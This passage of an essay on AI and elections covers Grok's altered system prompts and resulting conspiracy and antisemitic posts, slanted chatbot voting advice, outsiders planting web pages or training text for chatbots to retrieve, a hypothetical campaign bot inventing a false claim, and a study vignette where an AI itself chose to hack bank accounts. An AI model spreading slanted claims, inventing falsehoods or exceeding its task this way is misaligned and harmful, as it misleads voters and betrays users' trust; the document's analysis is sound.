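The first case began in February 2025. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), Grok's answers had been naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. xAI then acknowledged that somebody had changed the system prompt to shield the two men, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and removed the instruction. In tests that April, the earlier criticism was still missing from Grok's answers, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspects other controls, such as further training or adjusted probabilities. New search results could also have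 changed the answers.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, into answers to unrelated questions. A user who asked about a picture of a dog and others who asked about baseball were told about racially motivated killings of white farmers. Musk had repeatedly promoted the same theory. IT-Online quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI restored the old prompt, promised to review changes more closely and began publishing its prompts.

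This evidence points strongly to the prompt. The answers changed suddenly, the claims appeared where no training text or web page about baseball would have suggested them, and the company confirmed the cause. But xAI did not disclose who made the change or what it said, as *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out. Grok told users it had been instructed to accept the theory as real and to raise it even in unrelated conversations. That fits its behaviour, but a chatbot can make up what its prompt says. The employee may have followed an order, hoped to please Musk or acted alone, and Musk's interest in the subject is only weak evidence for any of these.

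On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general. If so, the person who wrote the instruction may not have intended this result. By 21 May, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions on both subjects.

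In July, Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". eWeek reports that Grok also allegedly insulted Turkey's president, and that a Turkish court restricted access to its content. Within about a week, people at xAI or people tracking its published prompts had offered four explanations.

| Explanation | Layer | Who offered it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
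| Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims | System prompt | PolitiFact | The published prompt |
| A code update late on 7 July brought back old instructions for 16 hours | System prompt, by accident | xAI | The timing of the posts, but not the code |
| Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" | The user's wording, and post-training | Musk, 9 July | Some of the posts that Grok was answering |
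| There was too much "garbage" in the underlying model | Training text | Musk, 12 July | Almost nothing |

The first explanation comes from Czopek (2025), *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and the next two come from Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler' on a bad update*. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a later post in which Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt.

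All four explanations could be true at once. Dataconomy reports that the instructions xAI blamed included "reflect the tone and context of the post". A bot with that instruction will tend to answer an extremist in kind, and can do so more fluently if its training text contained a lot of extremist writing. Removing any one of the four causes might have prevented some of the posts. xAI had changed the public prompt only days before the code update, so the dates alone can't separate their effects. xAI's account also shows a limit of publishing prompts, since an old instruction can return through code the public doesn't see.

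Another problem, this one with the new Grok 4 model, shows how an owner's politics can affect a chatbot's answers without anyone ordering it. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's statement that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but was made by xAI, and searched for what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this. If Musk had changed his mind about a subject, Grok's answers might have changed too, without anyone at the company intervening. If a feed's slant followed its owner's politics, that would suggest interference, but a chatbot that searches the web can produce the same pattern without any.

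### Tests of voting advice

In October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to support. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, it had given ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with that of two established online voting aids. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56 per cent of cases. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80 per cent.

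DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the PVV came first in 30 per cent of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25 per cent. There were 15 parties, so if every profile had led to its own party, the two together would have come first in about 13 per cent of cases. The centre-right CDA and three smaller parties almost never came first, even for profiles that matched their positions exactly.

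TRT World's *AI chatbots 'unreliable and biased' in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog* reports that the authority attributed the pattern to how the chatbots work, not to deliberate bias. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, suggested that a model picks a well-known party on the user's side because it seems a safe choice. The results fit this explanation. A company trying to help one side would gain little by also sending voters to its main opponent, and four chatbots from different companies are unlikely to have shared a political plan. But van der Burgt said that nobody outside the companies can work out why a chatbot gives a certain answer, so the lack of intent is inferred. A preference for well-known parties also doesn't explain why JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, came up surprisingly often.

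The authority tested five chatbots, now including Claude, before the municipal elections of March 2026. When the chatbots gave a first choice, they named a local party in 1 per cent of cases, according to ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP*, although local parties had won 36 per cent of the vote at the previous elections. People also vote for reasons other than policy, so even an ideal adviser might not have reached 36 per cent, but 1 per cent is still remarkably low. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* reports that the chatbots withheld advice in only 7 per cent of requests. The authority thinks the likely cause is that training data contains little about local parties, which would put them at an unintended disadvantage.

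A system prompt cannot easily make up for information the model lacks. Some Dutch organisations built voting aids on language models, one of them on Claude. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament, the Dutch government called such tools unreliable even under very strict instructions. An organisation that offers a voting aid is responsible for its prompt, but it may be unable to correct gaps in the developer's model.

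In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash advise 6,022 survey respondents in Germany, based only on their policy preferences and priorities. They compared the advice with a standard formula that picks the party closest to each respondent's views, giving more weight to the issues they care about. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as the formula did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW, two parties generally placed on the economic left. The advice would still have brought most respondents closer to a party that shared their views.

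This slant favours one end of politics more clearly than the Dutch slant does, but it doesn't show that Google wants the AfD to win. Gemini may have treated the AfD as representing the right in general, as the Dutch chatbots seem to have done with the PVV. Atkinson and Saproza call the biases extremely difficult to trace. Researchers could at least narrow down the cause by running the same profiles through the model with web search on and off, and through a version from before post-training.

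### Errors that favour nobody

A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline may keep someone from voting, but it is slanted only if such errors affect one side more. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on American voters' questions before the 2026 midterms. In October, 13.9 per cent of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Across all subjects, including candidates and their policies, 5.1 per cent of answers had a clear factual error. NPR saw one such answer, in which Claude gave voters in a Michigan district registration deadlines later than the real ones.

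The errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot produced three-quarters of the clear errors, and a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated. Anthropic objected that part of the study had used its API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the API and the website and found them similar. A published comparison would settle whether the errors came from the model or from the researchers' use of the API.

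These figures don't show a partisan slant. To find one, researchers would have to ask matching questions about Republican and Democratic candidates, or about districts that lean each way, and compare the error rates. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much more alarming result from researchers at the company Forum AI, who said that four chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". That figure combines three faults. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers had at least one factual error, and many of the others may have failed only because of the sources they cited.

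### Outsiders who write for chatbots

When a chatbot searches the web, people outside the company that runs it can influence its answers by changing what it finds. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the practice of raising a page's position in search results. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes a candidate for the board of a transport district near Denver. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that recruits candidates, found that chatbots had almost no information about the race. The candidate obtained profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia so that the site would list the race.

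His opponents gained from this too, and voters got information they would otherwise have lacked. A campaign could spread a false claim, such as the one about the hospital, in the same way, by placing it on several sites that chatbots search. A chatbot might then repeat the claim in a neutral voice without mentioning that it came from a rival. The campaign would have supplied the objective and the words, but an audit of the chatbot's answers would show only that it was wrong about one candidate.

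NPR reports that both campaigns and influence operations now write for chatbots in this way. The method suits covert operations, which may be linked to a state, because few people need to visit a website if a chatbot retrieves its text. Erikson also warns that a foreign actor could plant text in developers' training data. Counting planted pages would not show how well either method works, because a chatbot may never retrieve a page, or may retrieve it and reject it.

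The midterm study gives some indirect evidence of where planted material might get through. When researchers asked about attacks that opponents had made on a candidate, the chatbots generally cited less trustworthy sources than they did for other questions. Few reputable pages may cover a rumour, so the people who spread it can supply much of what a search finds. The study does not establish that anyone wrote those pages for chatbots. When asked who was winning a race, all the tested chatbots commonly cited betting markets, whose odds someone with enough money can move.

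Tim Chambers, who led the research for the study, has a commercial interest in the subject. He is a principal at the consultancy Dewey Square and co-founded its digital arm, which candidates ask for help with AI answers about them. Evidence that chatbots depend on poor sources is good for that business, so it would help if an independent team repeated the study.

Chatbot companies can limit outsiders' influence by choosing the sources for some questions. Bernard reports that OpenAI arranged to get information about voting procedures from the nonprofit Democracy Works and election results from the Associated Press, while Anthropic shows banners that direct users to Democracy Works' voting guide. This works for facts an official body decides, such as deadlines. There is no equivalent authority on whether a candidate's record is good, and a company that picked one would be making a political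 decision.

### Whether a slanted assistant changes its users' views

The experiments described earlier show that chatbots told to argue for a side can change people's opinions in conversation. An everyday assistant with a slant has no such instruction, and its user may only want help with a letter. Camargo cites an experiment closer to this situation, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which biased AI writing assistance influenced people's attitudes on societal issues. If the effect holds for ordinary products, a slant could change users' views even when they haven't asked for political advice.

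This could affect an election only to the extent that people use the advice and follow it. Suppose that 5 per cent of voters ask a chatbot how to vote, that a fifth of them follow its advice, and that it recommends a party to 15 per cent of users when an unslanted adviser would recommend it to 10 per cent. All these figures except the first are invented. If none of the users who received the extra recommendations would have voted for the party anyway, it gains 5 votes in every 10,000.

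That would decide only a very close election, but the number would grow as chatbot use grew. The biases of friends and canvassers partly cancel out, because they favour different parties. If millions of people consult the same chatbot, its slant pushes all of them in the same direction, whether or not anyone at the company intended it.

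## Who is to blame: the moral arguments and what the public thinks

An investigator can establish that a campaign wanted votes and that its chatbot invented a lie to win them, but this doesn't settle who deserves blame for the lie. Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame in certain cases like this.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument for that view comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

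1. We can fairly blame someone for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. Nobody can therefore fairly take the blame for some of the harm that such machines cause.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have predicted it. A system that learns by trial and error must make errors, so the delay is not a defect in the usual sense. Matthias adds that society cannot give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

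He also says that calling someone responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs or that she deserves reactions such as resentment or praise.

### A feed that the company has studied, and a bot that nobody watches

Matthias's second premise holds for an engagement feed only until the company studies the feed's effects. Suppose, as in the earlier example, an internal test shows that a reply weight of 5 makes users more hostile to their political opponents. The company still cannot predict which angry post will reach which user. But it knows the general effect and can reduce it by changing the weight, so it has the knowledge and control that the first premise requires.

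Before the test, the company has a better excuse, because it can say it didn't know. Published audits such as Milli and colleagues' weaken that excuse by giving any large platform a reason to check its own ranking. The excuse is also weaker if the company deliberately avoided testing so that it could plead ignorance later.

The unsupervised campaign bot is more like the lift. Nobody at the campaign could have predicted that it would accuse a particular candidate of closing a particular hospital, but they could have predicted that it would say something false. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 16 per cent of the models' factual claims were inaccurate. If a bot makes ten claims in a conversation and each has an independent 16 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83 per cent. Over thousands of conversations, false claims are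 practically certain.

Matthias rejects this kind of reply. He argues that statistics about a machine's overall performance do not help to assign responsibility, because they cannot rule out a particular error. His argument may excuse the campaign for the particular lie the bot told, but not for deciding to run the bot unsupervised. Similarly, we blame a drunk driver who could not brake in time for having driven at all. Matthias comes close to this view in a footnote, where he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without proper warnings. He calls that "a different point", but it seems to be the main point in the case of a campaign bot.

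His claim that we cannot do without learning machines is also weaker here. He discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist to check its results. A campaign can send canvassers instead, or limit and check its bot in the ways described earlier. If it does neither, to save money, it has given up control it could have kept.

*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) goes further and argues that technology creates no such gap. A small one does seem to remain. A campaign might test its bot thoroughly and monitor it, yet the bot could still learn to mislead only the most trusting voters, much as Williams and colleagues' model learned to treat a few simulated users differently. Staff who took every reasonable precaution would deserve little resentment. They would still owe voters an explanation and a correction, so they would remain responsible in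 the other sense that Matthias describes.

### Blaming the organisation

Sometimes an organisation seems more blameworthy than anyone in it. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that certain organised groups are moral agents whose responsibility does not reduce to that of their members. He thinks recognising this may close some gaps where individuals' responsibility falls short of the harm.

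A hypothetical vote shows how a group's conduct can differ from its members'. A platform's managers agree to lower the reply weight if the current weight makes users more hostile and the company can withstand losing some engagement. Three managers then vote.

| | Does the weight increase hostility? | Can the company afford the change? | Lower the weight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
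| Second manager | Yes | No | No |
| Third manager | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each manager votes consistently with her own beliefs, but the company has accepted both reasons for lowering the weight and still decided not to lower it. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have used votes like this to argue that a group's judgements are not simply the sum of its members' judgements. Here, the company is at fault for using a procedure that lets it disregard its own findings, and it can change that procedure.

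List (2021) compared AI systems with corporate agents. He proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the AI can act morally or somebody agrees in advance to take on the liability. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to act morally is too demanding. He also argues that such agreements fill gaps in responsibility only by relying on ordinary norms of group responsibility, so AI needs no special rule. Taylor, in *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, is more sceptical about group responsibility. He finds that existing models of it either do not fit the use of AI or would not solve the problems caused by having no responsible individual.

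Taylor's worry has a practical form in politics. A large platform will probably still exist after an election, so it can apologise, pay or change how it ranks content. A campaign organisation often closes within months, and a political committee may be little more than a name and a bank account. Blaming these groups achieves little unless the people who ran them also answer for what they did.

### Many hands

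In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson opposed both blaming only the person at the top and blaming everyone collectively. He argued that officials remain personally responsible for their own contributions.

The chain behind the delegated hospital claim has the same structure, with a sponsor, a consultant, a developer and a platform. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap attributed to AI is really a combination of many hands and collective agency. This is persuasive for the hospital claim because, although no person chose the lie, people chose to reward votes, set no limits and skip the checks, and we can judge each of those choices.

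It may be hard to find out who made the decisions behind AI-mediated political manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people and technical components now share tasks and affect one another, which makes it harder to reconstruct what happened. This is a problem of evidence, and better records would reduce it.

Blaming one party also does not have to reduce the blame on another. If a consultant and a sponsor both knew that the bot was lying and let it continue, each may be fully to blame.

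### The moral crumple zone

Organisations can also solve the problem of many hands too easily, by blaming whoever was nearest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a highly automated system, a human operator with limited control can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which followed the autopilot disconnecting and the pilots suddenly having to fly the aircraft themselves.

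A campaign could create a moral crumple zone by making a junior employee responsible for "reviewing" its chatbot. Reading 100,000 conversations would take more than 4,000 hours, as estimated earlier, so an employee given one 40-hour week could read about 1 per cent of them. If the hospital claim appeared in the other 99 per cent, the campaign could truthfully say that it had assigned someone to check the messages and that the employee had missed it.

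To tell a scapegoat from a negligent employee, it helps to know whether she had time to do the job, could see what the system was doing, and had the authority to stop it. The same questions apply to xAI, which blamed employees for unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt in February and May 2025. An employee who inserts a political instruction deserves blame for it, but somebody else decided how much review such a change needed, and blaming only the employee ignores that decision.

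### What it costs to blame the wrong party

A company can receive less blame for a harmful decision if an algorithm made it. The clearest experimental evidence is *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), in which Bigman and colleagues report eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had made the decisions than when a person had, and less likely to hold the company responsible. The main reason was that they did not think an algorithm was prejudiced. A platform might avoid blame for a political feed in the same way, since few people would think a ranking formula is hostile to a party. The studies did not test feeds, though, and users may be more suspicious of a platform whose owner is openly partisan.

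Blaming only the user for a chatbot's errors protects the company that designed it. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to companies that design a chatbot to sound confident and add a small warning about mistakes, which makes users responsible for checking its answers. They accept that users can be at fault, but argue that a public debate about individual conduct draws attention away from regulation and product design. If a voter misses a registration deadline because a chatbot gave her the wrong date, she could have checked it, but the company could have checked it once for all its users.

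Blaming only the developer is also a problem, because a campaign that sets no limits on its bot can then present itself as the victim of a faulty product. If everyone involved expects someone else to be blamed, nobody has much reason to prevent further lies.

### How people divide blame between a person and an AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how people in the United Kingdom and the United States assign blame when an AI system does something harmful. Participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. They then rated Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the losses, how much each was to blame and how well each could have foreseen the losses.

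In the main experiment, about 160 participants read about Brown, who wanted money for a political campaign. One group read that he had told the AI to hack the bank. Another read that he had only asked it to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided to hack accounts. In a third version, he only mentioned his plans, and the AI decided by itself to gather money and influence. Another experiment reversed the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

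| Who decided what | AI, causality | Brown, causality | AI, blame | Brown, blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown set the goal and the means; the AI hacked | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| Brown set the goal; the AI chose to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI set the goal and chose to hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |
| The AI set the goal and the means; Brown hacked | 56 | 84 | 57 | 87 |
| The AI set the goal; Brown chose to hack | 27 | 93 | 26 | 94 |

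Participants' blame of Brown fell from 87 to 50 when he left the means to the AI. It fell no further when the AI also chose the goal, even though Brown had asked for nothing in that case. Participants apparently cared whether he had ordered the crime, but barely distinguished between a vague request and a passing remark.

They also judged people more harshly than machines for the same conduct. An AI that chose to hack accounts received a blame rating of 74, while a man who made the same choice received 94. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, because a person can refuse an instruction more easily.

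### Adding the developer

In another experiment, participants also learned about the company that had developed the AI. Brown had asked only for money, while the developer had failed to carry out adequate security tests. Participants rated the developer 82 for causality, the AI 73 and Brown 38. Brown's causality rating had been 51 without a developer in the story, and his blame rating also fell, from 50 to 36. The AI's ratings did not change significantly. Participants therefore seem to have shifted blame to the developer from Brown, the other human party, rather than from the AI.

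The comparison is not exact because the two stories differed in other ways. The version with a developer left out Brown's political campaign and added that he had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked unsupervised. His absence should have increased his blame, which makes the decrease more striking. When Brown had explicitly ordered the hacking, adding a developer reduced his blame much less. He still received 86 for causality, compared with 78 for a developer that had known of the danger and released the system anyway.

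A final experiment divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his causality rating was 25, about half what it was when the story described a single AI. His blame rating fell from 50 to 28. If the same happens in politics, a campaign could reduce its share of the blame just by describing its bot as several components.

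Carro and Lagnado say that their results run counter to the responsibility gap, because participants continued to hold people responsible for what an autonomous AI did. The results show that the public will find someone to blame, but they cannot refute Matthias's argument, which is about who deserves blame. The objection to a moral crumple zone is that the person in it receives blame she does not deserve.

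### From a bank robbery to an election

The first three rows of the table correspond fairly closely to ways of running a campaign bot. Brown's order to hack the bank resembles the ordered claim, and his request for money resembles the delegated one. If voters reason the same way, a campaign could expect less blame for telling a model to "win these voters over" than for dictating a lie. That would reward campaigns for giving vague instructions, which make false claims harder to prevent.

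Several differences between these experiments and political manipulation could change the result. Hacking a bank is a crime with obvious victims, whereas a misleading political message may be legal and have no measurable effect. Nobody in the experiments had a reason to side with the bank robber, but many voters want the campaign to win. Participants also received a full and undisputed account of who had decided what, which voters almost never have. Nothing in these stories corresponds to a feed promoting a claim, because no user asks a feed to spread a rumour.

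Earlier research is mixed. According to Carro and Lagnado, studies of self-driving vehicles found that people blamed the system more than the human, while a study set in agriculture found they blamed a robot less than a person or a corporation for the same decision. An experiment that kept the hospital claim constant and varied only the campaign's instructions would be more useful than either.

### Do voters punish parties that deceive them with AI?

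*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three surveys, conducted between April and June 2024, on how Americans react to parties' use of AI. The first asked 1,199 people about fifteen uses. Running fake grassroots accounts on social media worried 76 per cent of those who rated it, and 70 per cent thought it broke campaign norms. Using AI to allocate a campaign's resources worried 50 per cent. Respondents disliked deception most, but many were also uneasy about routine uses.

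The third survey tested whether this disapproval reduces support for a party. The researchers told some of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and Independents about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, told others about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and told a control group nothing. Democrats and Republicans recognised their own side's deception as a breach of norms, but their opinion of their own party did not fall significantly. Independents did not lower their ratings of either party.

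Respondents reacted against the technology instead. In the second survey, of 1,985 people, 29 per cent of the control group supported a complete halt to the development and use of AI, compared with 38 per cent of those who had read about deceptive campaigning. In the third survey, Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party had been deceptive. AI developers may thus face part of the backlash against a campaign's deception, even if the campaign never used their models.

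This does not show that AI protects a party from blame. No group in the study read about the same deception without AI, and partisans might have forgiven that just as readily. The researchers also asked about parties, although the deception came from candidates, and a voter could stop supporting a candidate but still like the party. Jungherr and colleagues caution that participants read only short descriptions and that voters in less polarised countries may be less forgiving.

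### When a politician says that real footage is AI

Politicians can also blame AI for something that AI did not do. In August 2024, Donald Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a picture of a large crowd at a Detroit airport. Reporters at the rally and footage from several news organisations confirmed that the crowd was real. In September 2025, he said that a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already indicated that it was genuine. He added that he might have to blame AI if something really bad happened.

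The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend". As people learn that convincing fakes exist, they have more reason to believe someone who calls a real recording fake. To take invented numbers, suppose that 10 per cent of embarrassing videos of politicians are fake. Every politician shown in a fake video calls it fake, and so do 20 per cent of those shown in a real one. A denial then has a 36 per cent chance of being true. If 40 per cent of the videos are fake, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Dishonest politicians therefore gain credibility from deepfakes that other people make, at least until so many politicians lie that a denial is little evidence that a video is fake.

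In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. Across five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read about a real scandal or watched a video of it, then read an invented response from the politician. False claims of misinformation raised support more than an apology or silence did when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had watched a video. The video result is reassuring, but people may trust video less as fakes improve and become more common.

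A denial can also be partly true. The Republican video of James Talarico described earlier combined invented footage with posts he had actually written. He could have called it a deepfake and been right about the pictures, while leading voters to think the words were made up too. A journalist checking such a denial has to ask which part of the recording it covers, then look for the original file, footage from other cameras or witnesses.

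When a politician falsely denies that footage is real, the politician is to blame, along with any staff who knew the truth and repeated the denial. Because the footage is real, there is no deployer or developer to find and no model's behaviour to explain.

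## What the law does with each attribution

Laws on political manipulation differ in what an authority or claimant must prove about the person or company held to account. Some rules require intent, some require knowledge or recklessness, and some depend only on effects. Researchers can often measure effects, but evidence of intent is usually in private records. The table lists the main rules in the European Union and the United States.

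| Rule | Who answers | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on political advertising | Sponsors, advertising firms and publishers | None for parties and candidates; other people's messages must be designed to influence a vote or legislation |
| US federal ban on fraudulent misrepresentation | Candidates and their agents | Intent to deceive |
| US state deepfake laws | Usually whoever distributes the deepfake | Varies; often knowledge or recklessness, sometimes also intent to affect an election |
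| US defamation law, when the target is a politician | Whoever makes or repeats the claim | Knowledge that it is false, or recklessness about it |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Providers and deployers of AI systems | None; a distorting effect is enough if significant harm is reasonably likely |
| EU Digital Services Act, duties on systemic risk | Very large platforms | None for the duty; a fine requires intent or negligence |
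| US anti-terrorism law on aiding and abetting | Platforms, among others | Knowing and substantial assistance |

### Sponsors in the European Union

In the EU, a campaign has to put its name to its advertisements, but the main law on political advertising, a 2024 regulation, does not require them to be true and leaves their content to other laws. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*.

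In the EU, each political advertisement must carry a label that names the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. A notice must also name anyone else who paid, give the amounts, and disclose whether the money came from outside the EU. Under these rules, a committee such as Minnesota's North Star Dawn PAC would have to name whoever controlled it.

Any message by or for a party, candidate or campaign organisation counts as political advertising unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts only if it is "liable and designed" to influence a vote or legislation. Authorities judge this from features such as the message's content, timing, audience and objective, and do not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

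A campaign's chatbot seems to fall under these rules, since the definition covers messages sent by any means and includes in-house work. The rules exclude opinions that people express in a personal capacity and the unpaid hosting of posts. The regulation therefore covers the ordered and delegated versions of the hospital claim, but not the promoted version, which a resident wrote and a platform spread without payment.

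The regulation also restricts how campaigns choose their audience. They may use personal data to target online advertisements only if they collected it from the voter herself and she explicitly agreed to that use. They may not profile her by sensitive characteristics such as political opinion or religion, even if they only infer these from other data and get them wrong. A campaign that used a model to guess each voter's politics and aimed advertisements accordingly would break this rule even if every advertisement were true.

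Covert sponsors are harder to reach. In the three months before a vote, advertising firms may not serve sponsors from outside the EU, but they rely largely on the sponsor's own declaration, and a sponsor who hides behind a contractor may also lie about its identity. But firms must keep records of sponsors and payments for seven years, and authorities can demand them. In the last month before a vote, larger firms have 48 hours to comply. With such records, authorities might have learned much sooner who paid for the influencer campaign in Romania.

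Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the regulation fully applied, citing its requirements. Campaigns therefore have a reason to rely more on ordinary posts and influencers, for which payments are easier to conceal.

### Candidates and deepfakes in the United States

In September 2024, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces American campaign finance law, declined to write a new rule on AI. Instead, it issued an interpretation confirming that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology is used. Under this ban, a federal candidate, or someone working for one, may not fraudulently claim to speak for another candidate or party in a way that damages them.

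A candidate who cloned an opponent's voice to announce that the opponent had withdrawn would probably break this rule. The hospital claim would not, because the campaign makes it in its own name. The rule covers a party committee or an independent group only when it acts as a candidate's agent, which leaves out many sponsors of AI-generated advertisements. In spring 2025, the FEC lost the quorum of four commissioners it needs to open investigations or impose penalties.

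Telephone law is stricter in one respect, since many calls that use AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent even if the message is true. This follows from a February 2024 ruling by the Federal Communications Commission that such voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls. The fine for the New Hampshire robocall rested instead on a caller ID law that requires intent to defraud or cause harm.

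Many states have passed laws on political deepfakes, but courts have struck down some of the strictest. California's AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content "with malice", meaning that they knew it was false or were reckless about whether it was. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody video that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law. A federal judge blocked most of it in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law had allowed labelled parody, but the required label would have filled the whole screen in Kohls's video.

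The same judge struck down a second California law, AB 2655, which would have made large platforms remove or label deceptive election content. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Early in 2026, another federal judge struck down Hawaii's deepfake law on free-speech grounds.

Minnesota's law requires more proof about the sender, who must know that the item is a deepfake or be reckless about whether it is, and must intend to injure a candidate or influence an election. A court denied Kohls and a state legislator a preliminary injunction against the law on procedural grounds, so the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

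These deepfake laws generally cover realistic images, video or audio of a person. They generally don't cover a false written claim about a hospital, even if a model generated it and sent it to every voter in the state.

### The AI Act's four conditions

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies whether or not the manipulation involves a fake image. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and the official guidelines on it are non-binding. Those guidelines, the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, set out four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply.

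The ban's first condition is that somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. The ban applies to providers, usually the developers, and to deployers such as a campaign. Releasing a model under an open-source licence does not exempt the provider. Providers of general-purpose chatbots must take proportionate steps against manipulation they can reasonably foresee, and deployers must not bypass those safeguards.

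Second, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The European Commission describes deception as presenting false or misleading information that is meant to deceive people, or does deceive them, and that influences them in a way that undermines their free choice. A bot that lies to voters about a candidate seems to qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban can apply even when people know about a technique but cannot resist it. The influence therefore does not have to be hidden, which puts the law closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to that of Susser and colleagues.

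The third condition is material distortion, which means the technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The guidelines borrow from consumer law, under which authorities need to show only that a practice is likely to have this effect on an average person in the target group. For highly personalised manipulation, authorities may instead consider the effect on specific people. This would help against a bot that lies only to the most trusting 2 per cent of voters, since the average voter would never see the lies.

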